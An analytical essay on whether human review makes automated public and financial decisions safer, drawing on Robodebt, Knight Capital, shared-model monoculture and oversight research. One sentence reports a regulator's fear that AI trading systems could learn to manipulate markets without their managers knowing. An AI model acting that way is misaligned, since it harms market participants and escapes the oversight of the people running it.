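If an agency gives an official 58 seconds to review each claim and an auditor later finds 300 wrong decisions, all 300 carry the official's signature. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. When an employer can predict that many mistakes, it makes little sense to treat each one as a personal lapse. Italy's 2025 AI law nevertheless holds the person who makes an administrative decision solely responsible for it, even when the agency has used AI.

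Chiodo and colleagues find that involving the human more deeply makes an automated decision easier to explain but makes it harder to assign responsibility when something goes wrong. They call this trade-off unavoidable. They model a human-in-the-loop system as a program that can stop and put questions to a person. Each genuine question reveals something about what the program is doing, so one large black box becomes several small ones. But as the questions and answers accumulate, it becomes harder to tell which of them caused a failure. When an official only approves a finished proposal, it is clear who approved it, but the official understands little about it.

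The earlier example of a claim with two facts on the record shows how this could arise. Suppose the software prompts one official to confirm the second job and another to confirm the change of address, and both wrongly confirm them. The claim scores 50, and the software proposes a refusal. The claim would have scored 10 if either official had answered correctly. The agency can explain what happened, but it can't say which official caused the refusal.

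"Unavoidable" still seems too strong. The mathematics in the paper defines the different arrangements, but the argument for the trade-off is informal. In this example, the agency could rerun the software with each answer changed, see that both mistakes mattered and hold both officials partly responsible. The argument is more convincing for a long exchange with a language model, where a different early answer might have changed all the later questions.

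A court can order someone to pay compensation even when nobody can isolate the cause of the harm. Chiodo and colleagues cite British workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. No one could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to its share of the exposure. Within months, Parliament changed the rule to let victims claim the full amount from any one employer. Parliament's rule would be better for a welfare claimant, because she could sue the agency for the full amount and the agency could then seek a share from the software company.

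At present, it is easier to hold the deployer liable than the provider. A claimant challenging a refusal normally sues the agency, and the GDPR lets people claim compensation from an organisation that breaks its rules. Employers generally pay for mistakes their staff make at work, so the reviewer is more likely to lose a job or a reputation than to pay damages. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to spot a fault or prevent harm. It wants responsibility to lie with whoever can best prevent the harm.

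The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes it easier to sue providers. It treats software as a product. According to Bauer, it requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not the purely financial loss usually suffered by someone who loses a benefit or a loan because of a faulty score. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped with evidence in other claims, and Bauer sees no successor.

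Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, suggests using contracts in the meantime. A supplier that claims to have capable people overseeing its AI could promise to pay a large sum if those people fail. A supplier whose reviewers are there only for show would find that promise too expensive to make. However, courts in some countries refuse to enforce penalties far above the actual loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skill as a reason for a higher penalty. The payment would also go to the business customer, not to the person the decision harmed.

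### When like cases come out differently

People can plan their lives only if they can predict how an agency will treat them, and human review makes its decisions harder to predict. Suppose software wrongly refuses two claimants with identical files. If different officials review the files and each has a 40% chance of catching the error, there is a 48% chance (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) that only one claimant gets the benefit. The software alone would have treated them alike by refusing both.

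Neither claimant benefits from that kind of consistency. The inconsistency also shrinks as review improves. If officials catch 90% of the errors, the chance of different results falls to 18%.

Some decisions also only appear inconsistent. An official who knows that one of two claimants missed an appointment because she had fled to a refuge can treat them differently and apply the law more accurately. But an outsider cannot tell this official from one who found her more likeable, unless both write down their reasons.

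An agency can reduce arbitrary differences by giving its officials written guidance on how to use their discretion. German agencies can bind themselves in this way, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call such cases the borderline of what an agency may automate. The more completely the guidance settles each case, the less an official adds by applying it. An agency that wants to allow exceptions could record each one with its reasons and update the guidance, so that the next claimant in the same position doesn't depend on getting the same official.

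### How certain a vague standard can be

A rule that requires only a person's signature is easy to apply. Tests such as "meaningful" involvement are harder to evade, but they depend on how the decision was actually made. In the SCHUFA case, for instance, the outcome depended on how strongly a bank relied on a score. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the criticism that this approach weakened legal protection by replacing an objective test, whether any human took part, with an uncertain one that may be hard to prove.

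Businesses can fairly complain that they may have to decide how many reviewers to hire years before a court rules on whether the choice was right. Uber's fine shows how expensive a wrong guess can be. A large company can pay lawyers to reduce the risk, while a small employer may hire reviewers it doesn't need or give up useful software. The uncertainty also harms claimants in the UK, who can't tell from a refusal letter whether they have a right to human intervention.

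Campaigners make a similar complaint. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, from September 2026, describes the public sector's adoption of AI as opaque and unaccountable, and calls for regulation based on human rights. MPs from three parties supported the call. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found the law "patchy and confused", with gaps that leave some people without redress. Clear legal limits would help both businesses and campaigners, although they would set those limits in different places.

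A precise number would not solve the problem. If the law required five minutes per file, an official could leave each file open for five minutes while doing something else, and some simple claims take less than a minute. An open standard lets a court reject such tricks. The European Commission used an open standard in its draft guidelines on high-risk AI, which Bauer describes. Under those guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person can't in fact overturn the output.

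Regulators can keep the open standard and make it easier to predict by publishing worked examples or adopting presumptions like the ones Colorado's act allows. Organisations can help themselves by keeping better records. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, shows why an ordinary log is not enough. The log may record that the software proposed a refusal at 10:02 and that the letter went out at 10:03, and a secure log can prove that nobody altered these entries. But neither entry shows whether an official had the authority and time to stop the letter. An agency that also recorded the official's authority and available time could show a court that intervention was possible, though it would need other evidence, such as notes on the file, to show that the official had thought about the claim.

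## Whether a human decision-maker contains systemic risk

A single fault in an automated system can affect many decisions, and even a complete record of one decision won't show this. Supporters of human-in-the-loop requirements expect the people who make the decisions to notice. An official who needs time for each file slows a faulty system down, and after several strange refusals may suspect the software and get somebody to stop it. Officials also differ from one another, so their mistakes don't all hurt the same people. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for the human, two of which, resilience and friction, rest on this reasoning. They compare the human to a pilot who takes over when the autopilot sends a plane into a nosedive.

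How soon officials notice a fault depends partly on how the agency divides the work. An update might, for example, make the welfare agency's software wrongly refuse everyone with two part-time jobs, which affects 100 of the month's 10,000 claims. If one official signs everything, that official would see all 100 refusals but have only 58 seconds for each. If 16 officials spend 15 minutes on each claim, each would see about six of the faulty refusals in a month, among some 620 other claims. Reviewing each case more carefully can therefore make a pattern harder to see, unless the officials compare their cases.

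### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The department had long compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme described the old procedure in an overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Each year, compliance officers reviewed the files in which an overpayment looked most likely, about 20,000 in all. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay information.

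Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax data as sufficient unless the person disproved it. It wrote to people telling them to explain the discrepancy online, sometimes for wages they had earned five years earlier. If someone didn't reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then calculated a debt for every fortnight in which this average was higher than the person's benefit allowed.

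But the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so averaging could produce debts that people didn't owe, much as it had made Michigan's claimants appear to have hidden wages. According to Austaxpolicy, averaging suits students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to make people respond online. In September 2016 it moved from a limited release with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Its pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so it could expect to average the income of most of the others. By late January 2017 it had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of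 those who had been through the online system.

According to Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. A Senate committee received evidence linking the suicides of two young men to the scheme. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the unpaid debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people will share it, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total (The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, 2026).

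The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" in July 2023. It also found that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. This finding is direct official support for keeping a human in the loop.

### Whether case review would have cured it

The old procedure, in which officers reviewed 20,000 files a year, would have contained Robodebt because it was slow. The department originally planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken its officers 43 years. They would also have asked employers for better pay records, evidence the automated rule ignored, and found that many of the debts did not exist.

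A reviewer who only applies the rule adds much less. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when nobody responded. Early in 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Taylor noticed the fault and reported it, as supporters expect of a human in the loop, but the department launched the online system that year anyway.

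Staff could not always stop the software, even in an individual case. The Senate committee's report, which barnoldlaw's *Robodebt* (2022) reproduces, describes a woman with a brain injury who had asked for a review of her debt. Her record showed that the agency had paused recovery, but she kept getting calls demanding money. Staff first suggested the calls were a scam, but later admitted that the agency's computer was making them and that nobody could override it.

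The tribunal that heard appeals provides a better test of case review, because its members were independent, could examine the evidence and had the power to cancel a debt. Several members cancelled debts because an average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department obeyed each ruling in the case concerned but ignored it in others, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department used other evidence to recalculate it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. These reviews corrected the debts of people who asked for them, but the averaging rule stayed in force for everyone else.

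Income apportionment, another unlawful rule in Australia, shows what can happen when officials apply such a rule in good faith. Many payslips covered parts of two benefit fortnights without showing daily earnings, so the welfare agency spread the pay evenly over the days on the payslip. *Lessons in lawfulness*, by the Commonwealth Ombudsman (Anderson, 2023), gives the example of a casual worker whose payslip shows A$1,400, with A$1,120 earned in the first benefit fortnight and A$280 in the second. Spreading the pay evenly puts A$700 in each, so the second benefit payment may be too low.

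Anderson attributed the error to decision-makers who misapplied the law, and was satisfied that the agencies had genuinely misunderstood it. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) dates the practice to at least the early 1990s. The practice may have affected 5.5 million debts and about 3 million people, nearly six times as many as Robodebt. It ended in December 2020 only because Parliament changed the reporting rules for an unrelated reason.

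The individual errors were usually small. When the agency recalculated a sample of the debts, the median change was less than A$100, and a third of the debts increased. Software may also have done some of the arithmetic. Still, people made these decisions for decades without exposing the mistake. When decision-makers all follow the same instructions, their decisions vary less than supporters of human-in-the-loop requirements suppose.

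The overseers who could see the whole Robodebt scheme also failed. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the policy department while it was preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people.

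The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system followed the law, and ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years. In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but the policy department never had it finalised. The government gave way only after its own Solicitor-General reached a similar conclusion in September 2019, by which time the online system had run for three years.

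The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended ways to bring individual cases to the attention of people who can change the rule. For example, it said the welfare agency should tell senior officials about significant tribunal rulings, and managers should have a process for responding to feedback from frontline staff. Carney judges that reforms since then have given individuals adequate ways to correct errors in their own cases but have neglected measures to prevent systemic harm.

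### When many organisations share a model

One department imposed Robodebt on a whole country. Something similar can happen without a central decision if many organisations buy the same software, a situation Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). The term *monoculture* comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants.

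In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two employers hire from the same pool of candidates, one after the other. Each can use its own recruiter's ranking or a shared algorithm that is slightly more accurate than either recruiter. If both use the algorithm, the second employer gets the second candidate on the list, because the first has already been hired. If the second employer had used its own recruiter's ranking, it could usually have hired its first choice, who may be a better candidate than the algorithm's second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each employer does best by choosing the algorithm, but the two together hire worse people than they would have with their own recruiters, even if the software never fails.

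Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined the effects on candidates in *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022). They use the term *outcome homogenisation* for cases where the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. They measure this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' failures were unrelated. In their experiments, training systems on the same data reliably increased this ratio. Building them on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted the model.

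If five lenders use the same model and it wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, all five reject the same people. Each lender could hire a reviewer who reverses one in ten of these wrong rejections. If the reviewers work independently, the chance that all five uphold a given applicant's rejection is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so 5.9% of good applicants still can't borrow from any of the lenders. If the reviewers all react to the same cue, such as a missing document, they reverse the rejections of the same people, and the share who can't borrow from any lender is 9%.

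| How the lenders decide | Good applicants whom all five reject, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| One shared model | 10,000 |
| One shared model, with reviewers who react to the same cue | 9,000 |
| One shared model, with independent reviewers | 5,905 |
| Five independent models with the same error rate | 1 |

Independent reviewers help over 4,000 people here, and better ones would help more. If each caught 40% of the wrong rejections, only about 0.8% of good applicants would be shut out by all five lenders. But to match five independent models, each reviewer would have to catch 84% of the wrong rejections. Review also doesn't change Bommasani and colleagues' ratio. Each reviewed lender wrongly rejects 9% of good applicants, so five unrelated lenders with that error rate would shut out about 0.0006% of them. The five lenders here shut out 5.9%, which is 10,000 times as many, the same ratio as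 without review.

None of the five reviewers could detect the problem from their own lender's files, because the rate of wrong rejections there is 10% whether or not the other lenders use the same model. Detecting it would require comparing decisions across lenders, and competitors don't usually share their files.

Some evidence suggests that humans' errors overlap less than models' errors do. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani et al., 2023) examined commercial systems that handle text, images and speech, and found that some people got a wrong result from every available system and that improving a single system rarely helped them. In skin disease diagnosis, the models' shared failures followed a racial pattern that the doctors' shared failures did not. This supports the claim that people differ, at least when they reach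 their own conclusions. Reviewers who see the same score and the same explanation have less chance to differ.

Buying from different suppliers may not restore independence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models also tended to share errors across companies. Five employers who each chose an excellent model from a different supplier could therefore still turn away many of the same people. The figure of one in 100,000 assumes complete independence, which real models do not have.

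### When a machine acts too fast to approve

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital began using new software to send orders to stock exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, where a setting meant for that code activated an abandoned function. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made over four million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

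Nobody could have approved those trades one by one, because at one second each that would have taken 46 days without a break. Knight did have people who could have intervened. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, employees searched for the cause while the losses grew. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which spread the fault to them.

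The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, divide risk control between software and staff. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires trading firms to set automatic limits on the price, size and number of orders. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that reach them within five seconds of a problem. They must also have a kill function that cancels all of the firm's outstanding orders at once, so they can stop the damage before they understand the problem.

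A kill function can't reverse trades that have already gone through, so the automatic limits have to act first. One of them disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times, and a designated employee must then switch it back on. In Baum and Laux's terms, the gate is at the restart, where a person decides whether the strategy runs again.

A welfare agency could borrow the idea by having its software pause whenever weekly refusals or debts exceed a set number. Such a limit protects against accidents like Knight's. It would probably have done little against Robodebt, because the department wanted 20,000 letters a week and would have set the limit high enough to allow them.

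### What financial regulators say

Financial regulators worry about the combination of speed and shared models. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national regulators, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing move together. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025), it found that most authorities were still at an early stage of tracking this and lacked comparable data on which firms use which models and how heavily they depend on a few suppliers. Until regulators collect such data, nobody can see the overlap between the five lenders.

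The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole British financial system, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and lend too much to the wrong borrowers. In the five-lender example, all five would accept the same bad loans and lose money at the same time, which is the opposite of the earlier error. The committee also feared that trading systems might take similar positions and all sell in a crisis, or learn to manipulate a market without their managers intending it or knowing about it.

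These warnings concern an industry that already has many humans in the loop. British financial firms surveyed by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in 2024 said that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. In the same survey, three companies accounted for 44% of the firms' mentions of model suppliers. A bank employee approving a loan can consider whether the borrower will repay, but has no way of knowing that four other banks have just lent to similar borrowers based on the same model's output.

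### Which human can stop a failing system

Someone who monitors totals can find a fault much faster than someone who reviews individual files. About five of the welfare agency's 100 claimants with two part-time jobs apply each working day. If the software normally refuses one in five of these claims, it would refuse all five in a day by chance only about once in 3,000 days. A person who watches refusals by type of claim could therefore suspect a fault on the first evening, when most of the 16 officials would not have seen a single case. With 1,000 types of claim, false alarms would occur about every three days, but waiting for a second day's figures would remove nearly all of them.

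That person also needs the authority to halt the system and a way to do it without harming the people it serves. After doubts arose about income apportionment, Australia paused the recovery of about 148,000 debts in 2023 and 2024, and most stayed on hold until a court settled the law in July 2025. People told the agency that the uncertainty distressed them, and some had trouble taking up a job or getting a loan. An agency can limit such harm by deciding in advance what it will stop and who may restart it. For instance, it could suspend refusals and debt recovery while continuing to pay benefits.

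Totals can mislead as well. On a chart, Robodebt in late 2016 would have looked like a success, with more debts found each week at little cost. Only someone who opened the files could tell that many of the debts were false, and Taylor had said so months before. An overseer with the power to stop the system therefore needs to read a sample of cases and hear directly from the staff who handle them. The overseer must also be independent of anyone relying on the savings.

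## What makes human review work and what can be required instead of it

A reviewer needs more than the power to stop a system or overturn its output. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) used research from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to work out what else is needed. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if, and only if, that person meets four conditions.

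### Four conditions for effective review

*Causal power* means that the person can change the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work, or an objection that management always ignores, is only a "pseudo-option". *Epistemic access* means knowing enough to tell when to step in and what will happen next. *Self-control* means being able to choose a course of action and carry it out. Officials may lack it if they are exhausted or if their job is so dull that anybody's mind would wander. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly. A racist who overrides a university admissions program whenever it ranks people of colour highly may meet the other three conditions and still make the results worse.

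According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An official with 58 seconds per claim can't learn enough about it, so on this view the official is not to blame for missing a mistake, even after signing the decision. People in a similar position seem to feel this way too. In an experiment that ended in a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash than participants who had a meaningful choice (*Don't blame me* (2026)).

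Reviewers' intentions depend partly on their job. A hiring manager who must invite the strongest candidates and guard against unfairness may neglect fairness when the two goals conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers can't stop people with bad motives, but can make the work satisfying enough that others want to do it well.

The definition is hard to refute. Sterz and colleagues count automation bias as an obstacle to epistemic access, so if wrong advice misleads an expert radiologist, they can say the radiologist didn't know enough at that moment. They also deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because a factory robot and an admissions program need different kinds of oversight. To confirm that review works, an agency therefore has to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, as well as check the four conditions.

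### Twelve mistaken assumptions

In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of a reviewer. Two concern the software. Organisations assume that it will meet only the conditions its designers planned for and that it will pass unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and software work together. Organisations assume that automation doesn't sway people's judgment, that a decision isn't automated if someone supervises it, that the supervisor has real authority, that people and machines do better together, that overriding the system is easy, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight makes up for a system's faults. The last three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and want to do it properly.

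The EDPS gives an example of each. Babylon Health's symptom checker, which the British health service used, sometimes failed to detect heart attacks, and software that misses an emergency won't pass it to a doctor. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its suppliers relied on oncologists to catch such errors, but many oncologists lacked the time or the knowledge of the system to challenge it.

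### Duties that an inspector can check

A law requiring agencies to hire reviewers with self-control and fitting intentions would be nearly impossible to enforce, because inspectors need duties that leave records they can check.

Time is the simplest to check, because an inspector can divide staff hours by claims. The welfare agency would need 3,333 hours a month, or about 21 full-time officials, to spend 20 minutes on each of its 10,000 monthly claims. At two minutes a claim, it would need about two officials, but they would barely have time to open the files. If the software proposed 2,000 refusals a month and officials reviewed only those, the agency would need about four officials to spend 20 minutes on each.

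Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, another way to decide which claims need a person. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the software decides. If it contains both "grant" and "refuse", an official does. With the probability set at 99%, the software would leave out the right answer for at most about 100 of the 10,000 claims. The number of claims sent to officials would depend on how well the software could distinguish clear cases from doubtful ones. The guarantee is only an average, so a small group of claimants could fare much worse. It also fails if new claims stop resembling the past claims the agency used to set up the system.

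The agency can also make officials enter a provisional answer before they see the software's proposal. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with algorithms, though Sterz and colleagues note that people like such systems less. If the agency records the provisional answer, the proposal and the final decision, an inspector can count how often officials changed a right answer to a wrong one.

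A second official provides another independent view, which the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle. Reviewing every claim twice would take 42 officials, and the benefit would depend on how the agency settled disagreements. Suppose each official independently catches 40% of wrong proposals and overturns 3% of right ones. If either can override the software alone, they fix 320 errors but add about 561, leaving 741 wrong decisions. If both must agree to override it, they fix 80 and add about nine, leaving 429 wrong decisions, fewer than the 500 the software would make without review. But 420 of the software's mistakes would then stand, compared with 300 under a single official.

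Officials also need protection when they disagree with the software. Crootof and colleagues describe American states that require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing controlled drugs. The company behind it says its score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. An agency can promise not to punish overrides made in good faith, and let staff report faults without going through their manager. An inspector can then compare the careers of officials who override often with those of their colleagues.

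Logs of overrides also help, and Green suggests checking them for racial disparities. The paperwork can deter overrides, as Sterz and colleagues also point out. To reduce this risk, an agency can ask for a short reason for every decision, or for a random sample of approvals as well as overrides.

### Planted errors and override rates

An agency can find out how many mistakes its officials catch by planting some deliberately. Security staff who screen X-ray images are already tested this way, through a technique called Threat Image Projection. It inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they spotted each one. The EDPS recommends the technique as a model because it keeps people alert and gives them feedback, which welfare officials rarely get.

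The welfare agency could invent claimants, give them files with a known right answer and have the software's screen propose the wrong one. If officials catch about 40% of 90 planted errors, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 90) ≈ 0.10

so the true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. At 20 minutes each, the test takes 30 hours of officials' time. Spread over 21 officials, it gives each about four planted errors, enough to judge the agency's review as a whole but not any one person.

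Estimating the catch rate to within ten points may still be too imprecise to show whether review helps. If officials wrongly overturn 2% of right proposals, they add 190 errors a month. Review then reduces total errors at a catch rate of 50%, which fixes 250 errors, but increases them at 30%, which fixes 150. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 370 planted errors. The agency also has to measure how often officials overturn right proposals. If the rate is around 3%, estimating it to within one point takes about 1,100 claims with verified answers. At 20 minutes each, that is more than two months of one official's work.

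Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so an inspector should base them on mistakes the software has made. Planted errors also can't reveal a mistake in the agency's own rules. Michigan's managers thought averaging wages was correct, so they would not have planted it as an error.

The override rate is much easier to collect, but it isn't very informative by itself. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. At the welfare agency, three teams could each follow the software 95% of the time and get very different results.

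| Wrong proposals corrected | Right proposals overturned | Total overrides | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 200 | 300 | 500 | 600 |
| 25 | 475 | 500 | 950 |

A regulator who set a minimum override rate would make matters worse, because officials could meet it by overturning proposals at random.

### Loosening review in stages

The right amount of review may change as an agency learns more about its software. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The software may choose only from a short list of treatments for the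 skin. The state's contract with the company (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) lasts 12 months and expressly does not endorse the software. Patients who are physically harmed can still use any legal remedy that the contract doesn't waive.

Utah had already let software from another company, Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals for each class of drug, and about 10% of later ones get a safety review. The state hopes to relieve clinics of routine work (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Bressman (2026) called the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*.

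The acne pilot requires human review before the software's decisions take effect for the first 100 patients, then switches to correcting decisions afterwards. This saves most of the work of review and concentrates it in the period when people know least about the software. But 100 patients are too few to reveal a rare danger. If the software made a harmful choice for one patient in 200, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 100 was affected. With 500 patients, that chance would fall to 8%.

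A weekly sample can reveal a common fault but does not help most of the patients affected. If a fault affected 20 patients and a physician checked a random 10% of cases, the physician would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one, but on average 18 would go unchecked. The EDPS therefore recommends checking more often where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. An update can also introduce new faults, so a cautious regulator would restart the count after each major one. Welfare agencies would have to be more careful than Utah, because someone wrongly refused a benefit can lose their home.

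Some software acts too often for anyone to approve each step. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that handles dozens of letters an hour for a researcher. The agent would save her little time if she had to approve every reply, but she could miss a breach of confidence if she only looked at overall patterns. The paper proposes that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask, then inspect its work and revise the rules. Utah's short list of acne treatments is a simple rule of this kind.

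### Deciding whether to use the system at all

These duties all improve the review of software that an agency has already chosen. Green would first require the agency to justify using the software. He accepts that research may improve human review but sees limits to how much. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, and agencies usually adopt software because they think it predicts better than their staff. People who oppose police facial recognition because it is surveillance would still object even if a reviewer caught every mistake. Green fears that better review would make such systems harder to oppose.

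He proposes "institutional oversight," which has two stages. In the first, the agency justifies the system in a written report. Some uses would be forbidden outright. For the rest, the report would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is, based on rigorous tests of its accuracy and fairness and on whether its code and training data are accessible. Trustworthy software could mostly take over decisions that need little discretion. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy, people alone should decide. In the mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add software only if research showed that it improved their decisions. For example, a welfare agency might let software compare incomes with a limit but have people judge excuses for missed appointments.

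The agency would also have to show that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. Green suggests cheap experiments with members of the public, then tests with the staff who will do the reviews, and then monitoring after launch. Without such evidence, regulators should assume that review doesn't work.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides whether the agency may go ahead. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. They must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, which the council discusses at an open meeting. American federal agencies could use the procedure they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them. If Australia had required this for Robodebt,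 an honest report would have had to mention income averaging, which the proposal to Cabinet left out. Outside lawyers could then have objected before the first letter went out.

### Regulating people and machine together

Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to regulate the whole combination of people, software and workplace. American safety regulators have done this for decades. Railway rules require designers of automatic braking systems to keep the operator involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, explain what the system is doing and put urgent information in the centre of the screen. The screen may use no more than seven colours. Companies must record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience.

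Rules for nuclear plants changed after the accident at Three Mile Island, where an instrument showed an open valve as closed and no sensor measured how much water covered the reactor. Some applicants for a construction permit must now design control rooms according to the latest research on how people work with machines, and the regulator publishes 563 pages of guidance on screens, alarms and workstations. Rules for medical devices are looser, because devices and their users vary so much. Makers of certain devices must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively, but under the guidance the design need only be "logical and intuitive".

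A regulator of welfare software could likewise require the agency to test officials and software together, on the real screen and at the real workload. Crootof and colleagues also suggest lighter scrutiny for organisations that state clearly what their human reviewer is for. They criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act for splitting duties between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it, so that nobody was responsible for the combination of human and software. The final act gives organisations that use these systems more duties towards their reviewers but keeps the split.

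Crootof and colleagues, whose examples come from fields where failures kill people, concede that such detailed rules are expensive and that a human in the loop may not always be worth the cost of regulating one properly.

### Distrust, audits and bans

Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute bases his approach, *institutionalised distrust*, on the idea that people can trust a democracy because it doesn't rely on its officials being good. As the EDPS summarises it, organisations should justify each system, limit or rotate the terms of those who oversee it, have several people decide together, and keep each overseer's powers narrow. People should be able to challenge the oversight in court. Organisations should also disclose whether human oversight is genuine or symbolic, and how well it performed in tests. Laux acknowledges that this would not remove all risk, and the EDPS adds that it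 may fail where an organisation's own norms are biased. Rotation can also remove experienced staff, who in Allegheny County relied least on the scores.

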